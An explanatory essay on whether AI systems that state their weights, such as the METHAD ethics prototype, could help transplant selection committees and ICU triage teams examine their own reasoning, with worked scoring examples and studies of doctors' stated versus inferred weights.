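# Whether explainable AI improves human deliberation in clinical allocation decisions

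## How scarce treatments are allocated and what a weight is

An allocation decision determines which patients receive a treatment when there isn't enough for everyone who could benefit. Donor organs are the usual example. About 100,000 people are on the US transplant list at any one time, most of them waiting for a kidney, and US hospitals performed just over 49,000 transplants in 2025, according to KSAT's *How the US organ transplant system works and what to ask* (2026). Intensive-care beds can also run short, as many countries feared during the COVID-19 pandemic.

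Explainable AI refers to AI systems that give some account of how they reached an output. Some ethicists argue that such an account would help people who make allocation decisions even when they reject the system's advice, because they could compare their own reasoning with the system's statement of how much it counted each consideration. Whether it could help depends a good deal on who decides, how quickly, and with what information. In *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation* (2026), the European Society for Organ Transplantation reported that relatively few AI applications had reached routine practice, and held that AI should augment human expertise rather than replace it.

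### One organ, from donor to recipient

The process starts well before there is a donor, when a doctor refers a patient to a transplant hospital. A team there does a medical and psychosocial evaluation. For a lung, according to *Who gets a lung transplant?*, the team would probably include a lung specialist, a surgeon, a dietician, a pharmacist, a social worker, a psychologist or psychiatrist and a financial coordinator. A nurse coordinator typically condenses the test results and the team's recommendations into a summary of risks and protective factors for the selection committee, the hospital group that decides which patients go on the waiting list. Most of the committee's members also belong to the team that evaluated the patient.

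This step involves the most deliberation, if deliberation means weighing a case by stating, comparing and revising reasons. In *Engaging Patients in Organ Transplant Listing Meetings*, Pawar, Scholes-Robertson and colleagues (2025) describe the committees' procedure as structured and deliberative. It is much less clear how well the committees deliberate, because few researchers have observed them. A review protocol, *Guiding ethical principles in transplant candidate selection committees*, mentions a 2011 study in which Volk and colleagues observed the committees of four liver centres and reported themes of teamwork, consensus and respect. The protocol also warns that a committee that puts consensus first can fall into groupthink, and it cites evidence of bias in the psychosocial ratings of Black liver patients.

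When someone who can donate dies, an organ procurement organisation, a non-profit that recovers and distributes organs under a government contract, enters the donor's details into a national computer system. The software searches all listed patients and produces a new ranking for that organ, known as a match run. The United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), the federal contractor that built the software, explains in *Is it really a list?* that the order follows national policy written by volunteer committees of transplant professionals, patients, donor families and members of the public. For kidneys, the policy relies mainly on accumulated waiting time, with extra priority for groups such as children and patients whose immune systems are primed to reject most donor kidneys. People deliberated about how to rank patients when they wrote the policy, with no particular patient before them, and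 the computer applies that policy when an organ becomes available.

The offer now goes to the first patient's transplant team, which has one hour to accept or decline before the organ passes to the next name. Teams often decline. Husain, Adler and Mohan (2023), in *Radical Transparency to Improve Equity in the Kidney Allocation System*, report that more than 80% of kidneys from deceased donors go to someone other than the patient with the highest priority for them. *Adjusted Donor Age*, a paper on a scoring tool for this step, followed 389 consecutive kidney offers. Surgeons transplanted 110 of the kidneys (28%), and the clinical team declined 175 (45%), mostly because of the kidney's quality. The rest fell through after acceptance for reasons outside the team's control.

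Hospitals differ greatly in which donor organs they accept. Syed Ali Husain, a kidney specialist, says in KSAT's *Arizona woman's 3-year wait for an intestine* (2026) that patients at one kidney centre may get a transplant about 16 times as quickly as patients at another, partly because some surgeons have more experience with difficult kidneys. The woman in the title, Katherine Screws, had heard from her hospital that she could expect an intestine in about six months, but she waited three years. After learning from a procurement organisation how much hospitals vary in what they accept, she moved to another hospital and had her transplant within weeks.

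Officials sometimes bypass the ranking. They passed over listed patients in nearly 20% of deceased-donor transplants in 2024, according to a New York Times investigation that ran as the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Organ transplant system ‘in chaos’ as waiting lists are ignored* (2025). One kidney, for which a teenage boy ranked first, went to a man 3,557 places below him. The share was about 2% in 2016, according to FedScoop's *HHS launches public dashboard for organ donations occurring out of order*. Procurement organisations defend the practice as a way to place an organ before it goes to waste. Because of this practice, the actual distribution of organs can differ from the one the published formula would produce.

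### Triage in intensive care

Allocating an intensive-care bed takes far fewer steps, with no match run or committee of twelve. Ordinarily, the ward physician supplies information about the patient, and the intensivist, a specialist in intensive care, makes the assessment. *Decisions regarding admission to the ICU and international initiatives* (Bassford, 2017) points out that doctors often make these decisions under time pressure, with uncertain information, and when the patient can't take part. Researchers know little about how the two physicians weigh the various factors, according to *Physicians’ Views and Agreement about Patient- and Context-Related Factors*.

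Dutch physician organisations wrote a step-by-step rule that hospitals would have to follow by law in a national shortage. Abma, Olthuis and colleagues (2023), in *Putting ICU triage guidelines into practice*, tested it with eight triage teams from four hospitals. Each team received eight fictitious patient files, most of them 350 to 500 words long, and had to say whom it would admit if it had one bed, then two, and so on. The sessions averaged 56 minutes, or seven minutes a patient, and the teams knew they had time to spare. Intensivists often had the most say.

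On the first set of files, the four teams largely agreed, and all of them gave the first two beds to the same two patients. On the second set, two teams gave the first bed to a 22-year-old woman in hospital after her eighth suicide attempt, another gave her the sixth, and the fourth gave her none. All four had the same guideline. Eight teams are too few to show how often real triage would split like this, but the case shows that a written rule can leave much to the judgment of the people who apply it.

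### What patients can see

A federal rule, reproduced by FindLaw, requires US transplant programs to use written selection criteria that ensure a fair and non-discriminatory distribution of organs. The American Society of Transplantation's *Statement on living donor and transplant candidate selection criteria* says that patients can have the criteria on request, and that practitioners must keep the right to judge each candidate individually. Patients still choosing a hospital, though, are more likely to look at its website than to request the criteria.

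Rivera, Canizares and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Transparency in Kidney Transplant Recipient Selection Criteria*, measured what that patient would find on kidney centres' websites. Between June and August 2024 they collected the sites' text and used a language model, Llama 3, to search it for 31 selection criteria, drawn mainly from an international guideline. If all 255 centres had disclosed every criterion, there would have been 7,905 mentions. The search found 206, or 2.6%. The most common criterion was finances or health insurance, which 65 centres mentioned. No centre listed more than six criteria, and none listed diabetes or heart disease.

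The headline figure somewhat understates how much centres publish, because the researchers could read only 203 of the 255 sites and counted the other 52 as having published nothing. Among the readable sites, the share is 3.3%, and the proportion of centres with no criteria falls from 56% to 45%. The model also made mistakes. Its first version classified almost any mention of a disease as a selection criterion, and Rivera and colleagues advise readers to treat the retrained version's results as an overall estimate, not a judgment of any one centre. Some centres may hand out their criteria on paper, but even the 3.3% figure means that the websites publish very little.

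The rules have since changed slightly. Under the regulation in the eCFR, the official online code, hospitals in a federal payment scheme called the Increasing Organ Transplant Access Model had to post their waitlist criteria online by the end of the scheme's first year, in June 2026. The scheme covers the eligible kidney hospitals in half of the country's donation areas. It does not require hospitals to tell patients about the offers they decline. The government had proposed that hospitals review declined offers with their patients, but CMS's *Increasing Organ Transplant Access (IOTA) Model Frequently Asked Questions* confirm that the final rule of 2026 dropped this proposal. Husain and colleagues report that, among kidney candidates whose centre had declined at least one kidney that then went to someone lower on the list, 30% died or came off the list without a transplant. Those kidneys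 might not have saved them, but their hospitals had no duty to tell them about the offers.

The committee meeting is closed. In *I am in other people's hands as regards my health*, a study of people with cirrhosis, one patient on a liver waiting list says, "I don't understand what goes on at those meetings." In Pawar and colleagues' survey of 1,349 members of two US transplant and kidney organisations, 77% of the patients, caregivers and relatives wanted patients to have the option of taking part in listing meetings, compared with 27% of transplant professionals.

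### Weights and scores

Even a complete list of criteria does not show how much each one counts. A patient who reads that a centre considers frailty, family support and insurance cannot tell which of them would lead to rejection and which would barely matter. A weight is a number that specifies how strongly one consideration counts towards a recommendation. An allocation score is a formula that combines weighted characteristics of patients and donors to rank candidates. In the simplest kind, each patient gets a value between 0 and 1 on every consideration, and the formula multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results.

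Take an invented case with two patients and three considerations.

| Consideration | Weight | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Benefit | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Waiting time | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| **Score** | | **0.63** | **0.64** |

Patient A scores 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.45 + 0.12 + 0.06 = 0.63. Patient B scores 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.25 + 0.27 + 0.12 = 0.64. B ranks first by 0.01. A's much greater urgency gives A a 0.20 lead, but B gains 0.15 on benefit and 0.06 on waiting time.

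When the weights are visible, anyone can see how easily the order changes. Moving 0.02 from benefit to urgency, so that the weights are 0.52, 0.28 and 0.2, puts A ahead by 0.640 to 0.632. The scales matter as much as the weights. If the waiting-time values stand for three and six years on a ten-year scale, extending the scale to twenty years would change them to 0.15 and 0.30, and A would win by 0.60 to 0.58 with every weight unchanged. A committee that is told waiting time "counts for 20%" therefore learns rather little until it also knows what counts as a long wait.

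This formula is an interpretable model, meaning that a person can read the model's own calculation, here three weights and a sum. The formulas behind British kidney offers and American lung offers are of the same broad kind. A black box is a model whose calculation people cannot follow, because it is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret. A large neural network is too complex to follow, with millions of internal numbers and perhaps none that corresponds to urgency. Secrecy alone would make the formula above a black box to a hospital that received only the figures 0.63 and 0.64.

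Developers can offer a post-hoc explanation for a black box, meaning an account of the output that a separate method produces afterwards. One such method changes a single input and runs the model again. Cutting B's waiting time from 0.6 to 0.3 lowers the score by 0.06, which implies a weight of 0.2. This is exactly right because the model is a weighted sum. In a model where waiting time counts for more when the patient is also very ill, the same test would give a different answer for each patient, so no single weight for waiting time would be accurate. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation accurately describes what produced the output.

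### Predictions and value judgements

The table above contains two kinds of number. B's 0.9 for benefit is a prediction, for instance of how long the graft (the transplanted organ) will last, and it can be checked against what happens. The weight of 0.3 next to it is a value judgement about how much a long-lasting graft should count against another patient's urgency. People can give reasons for or against 0.3, but follow-up data can't prove it wrong.

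A disagreement about either a prediction or a weight can affect the ranking. If a surgeon thinks B's expected benefit is nearer 0.85 than 0.9, B's score falls to 0.625 and A goes first. A colleague who accepts every prediction in the table but thinks the sickest deserve slightly more weight arrives at the same ranking. The surgeon needs to support this view with evidence about grafts, while the colleague needs to make an argument about fairness. A committee that cannot tell the two disagreements apart will have trouble resolving either.

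Real systems routinely mix predictions with value judgements. US policy ranks liver patients largely by the MELD score, which uses blood tests to predict how likely a patient is to die soon without a transplant. Using that prediction to put the sickest first is a value judgement, since a policy could instead favour those who would live longest with the new liver. The Dutch triage rule separates the two more clearly. Its early steps use medical prognosis, though their aim of saving the most lives is itself a choice of values. Teams apply openly non-medical criteria, such as priority for a younger age group, only if patients remain tied. Abma and colleagues found that some teams brought in considerations of their own to help them avoid those later steps. These teams apparently found it easier to identify a medical difference between two patients than to choose one because she was younger.

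A weight can also reflect either an estimate from data or a value judgment. *Adjusted Donor Age* found that the odds of a poor outcome after a kidney transplant rose by about 7% with each extra year of the donor's age. A weight based on that figure is an uncertain estimate, because the figure comes from 110 transplants and has a plausible range of 3% to 12%. A negative weight on the recipient's age is harder to interpret. The same weight of −0.1 could be used because older recipients tend to survive for less time or because someone believes younger patients should go first.

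## The argument that stated weights expose a committee's own reasoning

Members of a selection committee give some weight to a patient's age, but they have probably never put a number on it and may not know how much it counts. In *How to use AI ethically for ethical decision-making*, Demaree-Cotton, Earp and Savulescu (2022) argue that a system with visible weights could help people see how they weigh a case themselves, even if they reject its recommendation.

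The three ethicists were commenting on METHAD, a prototype that researchers at the Technical University of Munich built to advise hospital staff on ethical dilemmas. They had in mind clinical ethics committees, which advise on difficult moral questions in patient care and usually discuss one patient at a time. Selection committees differ because the patients they list compete with one another for organs. The argument still applies to them, because it covers any group that must weigh considerations against each other.

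### How disagreement could help

The argument begins with the claim that people often have a strong moral intuition without being sure where it came from or how much each factor contributed to it. Demaree-Cotton and colleagues cite 2006 psychological research by Cushman, Young and Hauser in support. If the claim is right, a committee can sincerely explain a decision and still get the explanation wrong. It might tell patient B that patient A was sicker, when the members were really put off by B's two missed appointments.

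The system's weights, by contrast, are visible, like the 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in the invented allocation score.

The committee then compares the system's weights with its own. In the commentary's example, an AI recommends a course of action and shows how much weight it gave to autonomy (the patient's right to decide) and beneficence (the duty to promote the patient's welfare). The committee concludes that beneficence deserves more weight in this case and rejects the recommendation. Because the committee knows where it differs from the system, it can give a reason for weighing beneficence more heavily, and the patient gets a fuller explanation.

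The argument is appealing partly because it does not require the AI to be right. A poor recommendation with visible weights might lead to a more useful discussion than a good one without them.

But Demaree-Cotton and colleagues claim only that the committee gets an opportunity to explain itself. The committee could instead overrule the system in one sentence. If a hospital required written reasons for every departure, that requirement might expose more of the committee's reasoning than the stated weights do. The argument is also weaker when the committee agrees with the recommendation. Suppose the members' own weights were 0.3 for urgency, 0.5 for benefit and 0.2 for waiting time. They would put B first, as the formula does, by 0.72 to 0.53, and they might never notice that they give urgency much less weight than the formula does.

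### Transparency and accuracy

Demaree-Cotton and colleagues judge ethical decisions by two standards. A decision is accurate if it best fits the relevant values and principles, each with the weight it deserves in the case. It is transparent if patients receive an explanation in terms of those values and how the committee weighed them. They expect a system like METHAD to do more for transparency than for accuracy.

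METHAD's developers trained it on the verdicts of ethicists, so at best it can reproduce those verdicts. By contrast, an AI that reads lung scans can outperform radiologists because its training includes early scans on which radiologists missed a cancer that later tests confirmed. Demaree-Cotton and colleagues accept that pooling the verdicts of many committees could reduce the effect of any one committee's mistakes, and that even a system that only reproduces verdicts would be useful when there is no time for a committee to meet.

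They also doubt that lessons from easy cases carry over to hard ones. It is fairly clear that doctors should operate on an unconscious adult if the surgery will probably save her life, despite the pain afterwards. It is much less clear whether a child should go through three months of painful intensive care for a tiny chance of an acceptable quality of life. They take this question from the British case of Charlie Gard. The trade-off that justifies the adult's surgery may be wrong for the child. They suggest that in cases like his, a system could still show which weights favour continuing treatment and which favour stopping, so that people who disagree can see why.

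In allocation, their worry about training data applies much more to the weights than to the predictions. Developers can train a system on the outcomes of thousands of grafts, and it may predict B's benefit better than a surgeon does, but there are no such outcomes to train the weights on.

Transparency could still improve accuracy indirectly. If a committee discovers that it has been giving age more weight than its members think right, and corrects this, its decisions become more accurate by Demaree-Cotton and colleagues' definition. This can happen even if the system's recommendations are no better than the committee's.

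### What the committee learns about A and B

In the invented example, B leads A by 0.64 to 0.63. Suppose the committee prefers A. Moving weight from benefit to urgency raises A's score by 0.5 times the amount moved, because A has 0.9 on urgency and 0.4 on benefit. It lowers B's score by 0.4 times that amount, because B has 0.5 on urgency and 0.9 on benefit. The gap of 0.01 therefore shrinks by 0.9 times the amount moved, so moving more than 0.01 / 0.9, or about 0.011, puts A first.

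A change of about one percentage point in two weights is enough to explain the disagreement. This is useful to know because the members might have thought that they and the system saw the two patients in fundamentally different ways. But they cannot tell from their preference for A which number they disagree with, because several other changes would have the same effect.

| What the committee might believe | Change that produces a tie |
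|---|---|
| Urgency deserves more weight and benefit less | Move 0.011 |
| Urgency deserves more weight and waiting time less | Move 0.014 |
| Waiting time deserves more weight and benefit less | Move 0.05 |
| B will benefit less than the system predicts | Lower B's benefit from 0.9 to 0.867 |

The members could all prefer A while each holds a different one of these beliefs. The committee may also be considering something the formula leaves out, such as whether anyone can look after B at home. The weights narrow a vague disagreement to a few possibilities, but the members still have to work out which one applies to them.

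Committee members might pick the weight that is easiest to defend. A member who prefers A for a bad reason, perhaps because A is a friend of a colleague, can say that urgency deserves slightly more weight, and a slight increase will be enough to put A first. The comparison doesn't show whether the weight led to the preference or was chosen afterwards to justify it.

The committee can partly check a change in weights against its earlier decisions. Suppose that last month it compared patients C and D, who both scored 0.5 on waiting time. C scored 0.8 on urgency and 0.3 on benefit, while D scored 0.4 and 1.0. The formula put D first by 0.60 to 0.59, and the committee agreed. Any shift from benefit to urgency large enough to put A ahead of B would also have put C ahead of D. So the committee must either admit that it would now decide last month's case differently or take the extra weight from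 another criterion. Moving 0.02 from waiting time to urgency gives the committee's preferred order in both cases, but the committee then has to explain why waiting time should count for less.

### How METHAD works

METHAD is more complicated than a weighted sum. In *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic*, Meier, Hein and colleagues (2022) based it on three of the philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's four widely used principles of medical ethics: beneficence, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and respect for autonomy. They left out the fourth, justice. The user enters up to twenty values about the patient and the proposed treatment, such as the likely gain in life expectancy, the chance of achieving it, and whether the patient is capable of making the decision. METHAD then outputs a number from 0 (strongly against the treatment) to 1 (strongly in favour).

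The calculation uses a fuzzy cognitive map, which is a network of named concepts joined by weighted links. METHAD's map has 21 nodes and 54 links. One node stands for autonomy, for example, and another for beneficence. Link weights in such maps run from −1 to 1. A positive weight means that an increase in one node raises the next, and a negative weight means that it lowers it. Mkhitaryan, Giabbanelli and colleagues (2021), in *FCMpy*, give the basic rule for updating the nodes:

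Aᵢ(t+1) = f( Σⱼ wⱼᵢ · Aⱼ(t) ), where f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−λx))

Aᵢ(t) is the value of node i at step t, wⱼᵢ is the weight of the link from node j to node i, and λ determines how steep the S-shaped curve f is. To update a node, the computer multiplies the value of each node that feeds into it by the weight of the link, adds up the results, and uses f to convert the total to a value between 0 and 1. Meier and colleagues describe the same steps in words. The computer repeats these steps until the values settle, although Vasilakakis and Iakovidis (2026) point out in *Interpretable Synthetic Medical Tabular Data Generation for Clinical Decision Support* that settling is not guaranteed. Their version also adds in the node's own previous value.

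The ethicists on the Munich team advised on which concepts to include and which to connect, but the weights came from training. The team collected 69 cases from published casebooks and textbooks, each with an answer for or against the treatment. Where a book gave no answer, the institute's ethicists judged what a clinical ethics committee would most likely decide. A genetic algorithm then searched for weights that reproduced the answers. It started with random sets of weights, kept those that came closest, combined them into new sets with occasional random changes, and repeated the process.

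Meier and colleagues trained METHAD on two thirds of the cases and tested it on the rest, using three splits and training ten models on each. They counted an output of 0.5 or more as approval. METHAD agreed with the ethicists on 92% of the training cases and 75% of the held-back cases, where a coin toss would average 50%. Agreement on the held-back cases was 83% for withholding or withdrawing treatment, 60% for futile treatment, and only 27% for mental health, which had just three cases in the whole collection. In *Large Language Models versus Fuzzy Cognitive Maps for Solving Moral Dilemmas*, Meier (2026) writes that clinical use would require much higher agreement and that people should make the real decisions for now.

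### Patients who refuse treatment

METHAD did badly at first on patients who were fully capable of deciding and refused a highly beneficial treatment. The textbook example is a Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion. Most ethicists hold that doctors must respect such a refusal even if the patient will die. METHAD's outputs for treating these patients against their will were consistently 0.3 to 0.6 higher than the ethicists' answers.

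The developers traced the problem to the training cases. In most of them, a large medical benefit with few side effects coincided with a recommendation to treat, and the patient usually wanted the treatment too. Too few cases showed that a refusal could override the benefit. The team added variations in which the patient's autonomy determined the recommendation. In the published results, refusals have the highest agreement of any category, at 92% on held-back cases.

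The ethicists noticed the error because the outputs contradicted answers they were already sure of, and their published explanation refers to the mix of cases, not to any particular weight. The episode is therefore weak evidence that visible weights helped. The ethicists corrected the system, but Demaree-Cotton and colleagues' argument also requires the system to prompt people to reconsider their own weighing.

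The refusals also show that some considerations are poorly suited to weighting. A competent refusal works more like a veto, since no amount of medical benefit makes up for it. The same is true in selection committees, where if a patient does not want a transplant, it does not matter how urgent the case is or how long the graft would last.

### The missing principle

METHAD leaves out justice, the principle that matters most for allocation. Meier and colleagues explain that theories of fair distribution conflict. An egalitarian would stress equal access, while a utilitarian would try to do the most good overall. Countries also disagree, as their different rules for intensive-care beds during the COVID-19 pandemic showed. The team did not want to build one country's politics into a pilot study, so METHAD assesses one patient at a time and leaves questions of fairness between patients to the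 user.

METHAD therefore could not choose between A and B. A doctor could enter each patient's details separately, and METHAD might well favour a transplant for both, without taking B's longer wait into account. If someone ranked the patients by their two outputs anyway, the ranking would depend on how much each stood to gain and what each wanted. That amounts to a disputed view about fair distribution, even though nobody on the team chose it.

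Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Justice*, call the omission a missed opportunity and say that an algorithm that ignores justice is unethical. They argue that the other principles cannot be separated from social conditions, because patients have had unequal access to care before they reach the hospital. A low expected benefit from treatment, for example, may partly reflect years of worse care.

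Coin and Dubljević (2022), in *Using Algorithms to Make Ethical Judgements*, add that METHAD leans towards intervention. In their view, it has no neutral midpoint, counts good and bad outcomes twice, and omits fairness considerations that might weigh against intervention. The double counting seems to be a more serious design problem than the missing midpoint, since beneficence and non-maleficence both rely on life expectancy and quality of life. The missing midpoint would be easy to fix by labelling outputs near 0.5 as undecided. Coin and Dubljević also note that many inputs are subjective, so two users could get different outputs for the same patient. A committee that disagrees with METHAD's output might therefore be disagreeing with the judgements of the person who entered the inputs.

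### Link weights and the weight of a principle

METHAD supports Demaree-Cotton and colleagues' argument only if people can see how much each principle counted in the case before them. In their example, the AI specifies "the exact values or weights it has assigned to autonomy versus beneficence". Hein, Meier and colleagues (2022), in *A Fuzzy-Cognitive-Maps Approach to Decision-Making in Medical Ethics*, say that METHAD is highly interpretable. This is true compared with a large neural network, because every node has a meaning and anyone can look up the 54 weights. But those weights belong to the links between nodes and are the same for every patient, so they don't show how much a principle influenced a particular case, which varies.

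The S-shaped curve is one cause. Suppose the link from beneficence to the output has a weight of 0.8 and λ is 5. If the output is 0.50, raising the value of beneficence by 0.1 lifts it to about 0.60. If other considerations have already brought the output to 0.95, the same increase lifts it only to about 0.966. The increase has about six times as much effect in the first case, although the link weight is the same. A principle can also affect the output by more than one route. Meier and colleagues mention that the autonomy node may pass its value to another node, which represents whether to follow the patient's wishes. A committee would have to combine all the links along each route to find out how much autonomy counted.

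Someone could measure a principle's influence in a particular patient's case by slightly changing the value of one node, running the map again and seeing how far the output moves. The committee would need to do this separate calculation for every patient. METHAD can also graph how its values change from step to step. For a competent refusal, the graph first spikes because of the medical benefits, then falls once the patient's capacity to decide comes into play. At least part of this pattern reflects how many links the information has to pass through, though it looks like somebody changing their mind.

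It is also unclear how much any one of the 54 weights means. In each round the algorithm learned from about 46 original cases, and quite different sets of weights may fit so few cases about equally well. Because the search involves chance, Meier and colleagues averaged their results over the ten models trained on each split. A committee that compared itself with one of those models might conclude that it gave beneficence too little weight, but conclude from another that it gave beneficence too much.

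A simple allocation score has none of these difficulties, because a weight of 0.3 on benefit means the same for every patient. The argument therefore works better for such a score than for the AI system that prompted it.

### A model of the surgeon's own judgement

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* proposes a system that would compare people with themselves, with kidney allocation as the test case. The paper describes a surgeon who had a few minutes at 3 a.m. to choose which of his patients would receive a dead donor's kidney. He was groggy, had no time to read the charts, and presumably liked some patients more than others. Under the US national ranking, a kidney is normally offered for a named patient, so surgeons more often have to decide whether to accept it than who should receive it, but they may be just as tired and rushed.

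The researchers would first ask the public and medical staff which features of patients should and should not influence who gets a kidney. They would then show participants many pairs of patients for whom these features conflict and ask them to choose one or flip a coin. They would use machine learning to infer from each person's choices how that person weighs the features. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg prefer this to asking for the weights directly, because people seem better at naming relevant features than at reporting how much each should count.

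The model should also predict what the person would judge if informed, rational and unbiased. To correct for ignorance, researchers could measure how choices change when participants get more information. To correct for confusion, they could vary the number of features participants consider at once. The surgeon at 3 a.m. would then compare his choice with the model's prediction. He could be more confident if they matched, while a mismatch would give him a reason to reconsider or, if there was time, to ask an ethics committee.

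A model of a surgeon's own past choices can teach him about his own reasoning more directly than METHAD can. METHAD's weights come from other people's verdicts, so a surgeon who disagrees with it may just have different values. If he disagrees with a model of his own choices, either something has gone wrong in that decision or the patient has some feature that the model does not cover. A selection committee would also have to combine its members' models into one, and Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg acknowledge that the best method is unclear.

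The corrections are the most speculative part, and the researchers had not tested all of them. Some would require a judgement about which of a person's views to trust. Skorburg, Sinnott-Armstrong and Conitzer (2020), in *AI Methods in Bioethics*, suggest comparing the features that people say should count with those that influence their choices. If people say that religion should not matter but their choices show that it does, the researchers would remove religion from the model. This is reasonable because most people regard religion as irrelevant to who gets a kidney. The right correction is less obvious when someone says that a patient's children should not count but repeatedly favours parents. That could be a bias, or the person may have learned from the cases that children do matter to them.

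Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg also raise a difficulty with learning from weights. They think it unlikely that each moral consideration has a simple weight, as if one could subtract four kilograms of fault from five kilograms of dependants. Having five children might be a reason to give a patient a kidney, but much less of a reason if the patient has been convicted of child abuse. A short time on the waiting list might count less against a patient whose doctors were slow to diagnose the disease.

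If a factor's proper weight can vary between patients, the stated weights of an additive score describe the score accurately but are a poor guide to how a thoughtful committee reasons. A member who counts dependants for one patient and not for another may be following a good rule, but would look inconsistent next to a formula that always gives dependants a weight of 0.2.

### Whether there is a problem to solve

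In *AIgorithmic Ethics*, Sauerbrei, Hallowell and Kerasidou (2022) call METHAD a "technically sweet solution to a non-problem". A technically sweet project is so satisfying to build that its makers don't stop to ask what it is for. They object that METHAD's developers never explained why AI was the right way to help people make ethical decisions.

Meier points out that ethics committees are labour-intensive and sometimes slow to respond, and the developers suggest that a system could help to train students or give patients and relatives informal guidance in cases that never reach a committee. These are reasons to want a teaching tool or a faster, less labour-intensive substitute, but they don't show that committees make decisions badly.

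METHAD's developers concede that its process will inevitably be more opaque than a good discussion among skilled ethicists. Demaree-Cotton and colleagues claim nearly the reverse, since they regard people's own reasoning as partly a black box. Both could be right. In a good discussion people give reasons that everyone can understand, whereas METHAD produces a number and no verbal argument. But the reasons people give may not be the ones that influenced them. Sauerbrei and colleagues have a strong case if the two usually match, but if they often differ, that is a problem visible weights might help with.

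Only evidence can settle this, and there was very little when the debate began. *Should Artificial Intelligence be used to support clinical ethical decision-making?* (Benzinger, Ursin and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 44 papers that gave reasons for or against such systems. One drew on empirical research, and most did not discuss whether people could understand how a system reached its output.

### What the argument predicts

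Researchers can test Demaree-Cotton and colleagues' argument by giving two sets of committees the same recommendation and showing the weights to only one set. Without that comparison, any effect might come from the recommendation rather than the weights.

If the argument is right, people who see the stated weights should come to know their own better. Researchers could test this by asking them how much each consideration counts and comparing the answers with weights inferred from their choices. They would have to watch for anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first figure one sees. Rahimzadeh and colleagues warn that this tendency may apply to algorithms. A member who reports a weight of 0.5 for urgency because the screen showed 0.5 has learned nothing about their own reasoning.

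Committees that see the weights should also give better reasons when they depart from the recommendation. "Urgency should count for more here, because A may not survive until the next offer" is a better reason than "clinical judgement", which a committee could give for any decision.

Committees that see the stated weights should catch more errors, both in the system and in their own thinking. For example, a surgeon who sees that a patient's predicted benefit depends on an outdated test result can correct it. Success would mean that committees reject more of the bad recommendations without rejecting more of the good ones. If they merely agree with the system more often, the weights may have led to over-reliance, where committees follow advice even when it is wrong.

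Finally, some decisions should change, and for the reasons the committee states. A committee that puts A first because urgency deserves more weight than benefit should apply the same weights to the next patients. If it still ranks a pair like C and D as it did before, urgency was probably not why it changed its mind.

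## Whether people know the weights behind their own judgements

A system that states its weights can teach the members of a selection committee little about themselves if they already know how they weigh urgency against benefit. The argument for stated weights therefore depends on a difference between the weights people report and the weights their decisions follow. Psychologists have been measuring this difference since the 1970s, usually by having people judge many invented cases and then asking how much weight they gave each factor.

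### Inferring weights from decisions

Nobody can observe a weight in someone's head, so researchers estimate it. They present many cases with varying features, record a judgement on each, and use regression, a statistical method that finds the weights that best reproduce the judgements. For ratings, the usual model is:

rating = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ + error

Each x is the value of one feature, each b is the weight on that feature, and b₀ is a constant. Regression finds the values of b that minimize the sum of the squared errors.

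Suppose a surgeon rates the priority of four invented patients from 0 to 100.

| Patient | Urgent | Large benefit | Family support | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | Yes | 20 |
| 2 | Yes | No | No | 62 |
| 3 | No | Yes | No | 38 |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 76 |

The two urgent patients average 69 and the other two average 29, so the fitted weight for urgency is 40. The same comparison gives 16 for a large benefit (57 against 41) and −2 for family support (48 against 50). With a constant of 22, these weights reproduce all four ratings exactly. If the surgeon says that the three features counted 5, 3 and 2 out of 10, the order is right, but the 2 is too high because family support had almost no effect on the ratings.

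Four cases are far too few in practice, because a weight of −2 could come from one careless rating. The arithmetic is this simple only because the features vary independently. If every urgent patient also had good family support, nobody could tell which the surgeon was responding to.

When people choose between two patients instead of rating them, researchers often use the Bradley-Terry model:

ln [P(A) / P(B)] = Σᵢ βᵢ (Aᵢ − Bᵢ)

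P(A) is the probability of choosing patient A, Aᵢ and Bᵢ are the two patients' values on feature i, and βᵢ is the weight. For example, a person might have a weight of 0.5 per dependant and 0.2 per year of waiting. If A has two more dependants and B has waited three years longer, the sum is 0.5 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.4, which gives a 60% chance of choosing A. Under this model, even if the person's weights never change, they will choose B in about four out of ten such cases.

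Weighted sums often fit doctors' judgements well. In *Judgement analysis of case severity and future risk of disability*, a study of Irish general practitioners (GPs) assessing back pain, weighted sums explained on average 78% of the variation in each doctor's ratings of severity and 71% of the variation in their ratings of future disability. But a good fit doesn't prove that the doctor was adding up weighted factors. The study protocol *Do physician outcome judgments and judgment biases contribute to inappropriate use* notes that such a model can predict a physician's judgements accurately without showing what the physician was thinking.

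### What doctors say and what they do

Evans, Harries and colleagues (1995), in *General practitioners' tacit and stated policies*, applied the method to 35 GPs in and around Plymouth, England. Each doctor read 130 invented cases on a computer and rated how likely they were to prescribe a cholesterol-lowering drug. The cases had 13 features, which varied almost independently. Afterwards the doctors scored each feature from 0 to 10 for how much it had influenced them, and indicated in which direction. Usable ratings came from 33 doctors and stated weights from 34.

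| Feature | Median stated weight | Mean fitted weight | Doctors who said it favoured prescribing | Doctors with a significant positive fitted weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cholesterol level | 9.0 | 0.38 | 34 | 31 |
| Diabetes | 7.0 | 0.15 | 28 | 20 |
| Family history of heart disease | 7.0 | 0.06 | 31 | 7 |
| Patient's wish for treatment | 6.0 | 0.17 | 27 | 16 |
| Evidence of diseased arteries | 6.0 | 0.09 | 28 | 6 |
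| High blood pressure | 6.0 | 0.06 | 27 | 7 |

Nearly all the doctors knew that cholesterol mattered most. They were much less accurate about the other features, and they mostly overestimated how many they had used. The last column exaggerates this somewhat, because a small but real weight can fail a test of statistical significance, but the averages don't depend on that test. The doctors gave diabetes and family history the same median score, although diabetes had two and a half times the fitted weight. They also scored the patient's own wishes and high blood pressure equally, although the patient's wishes counted nearly three times as much.

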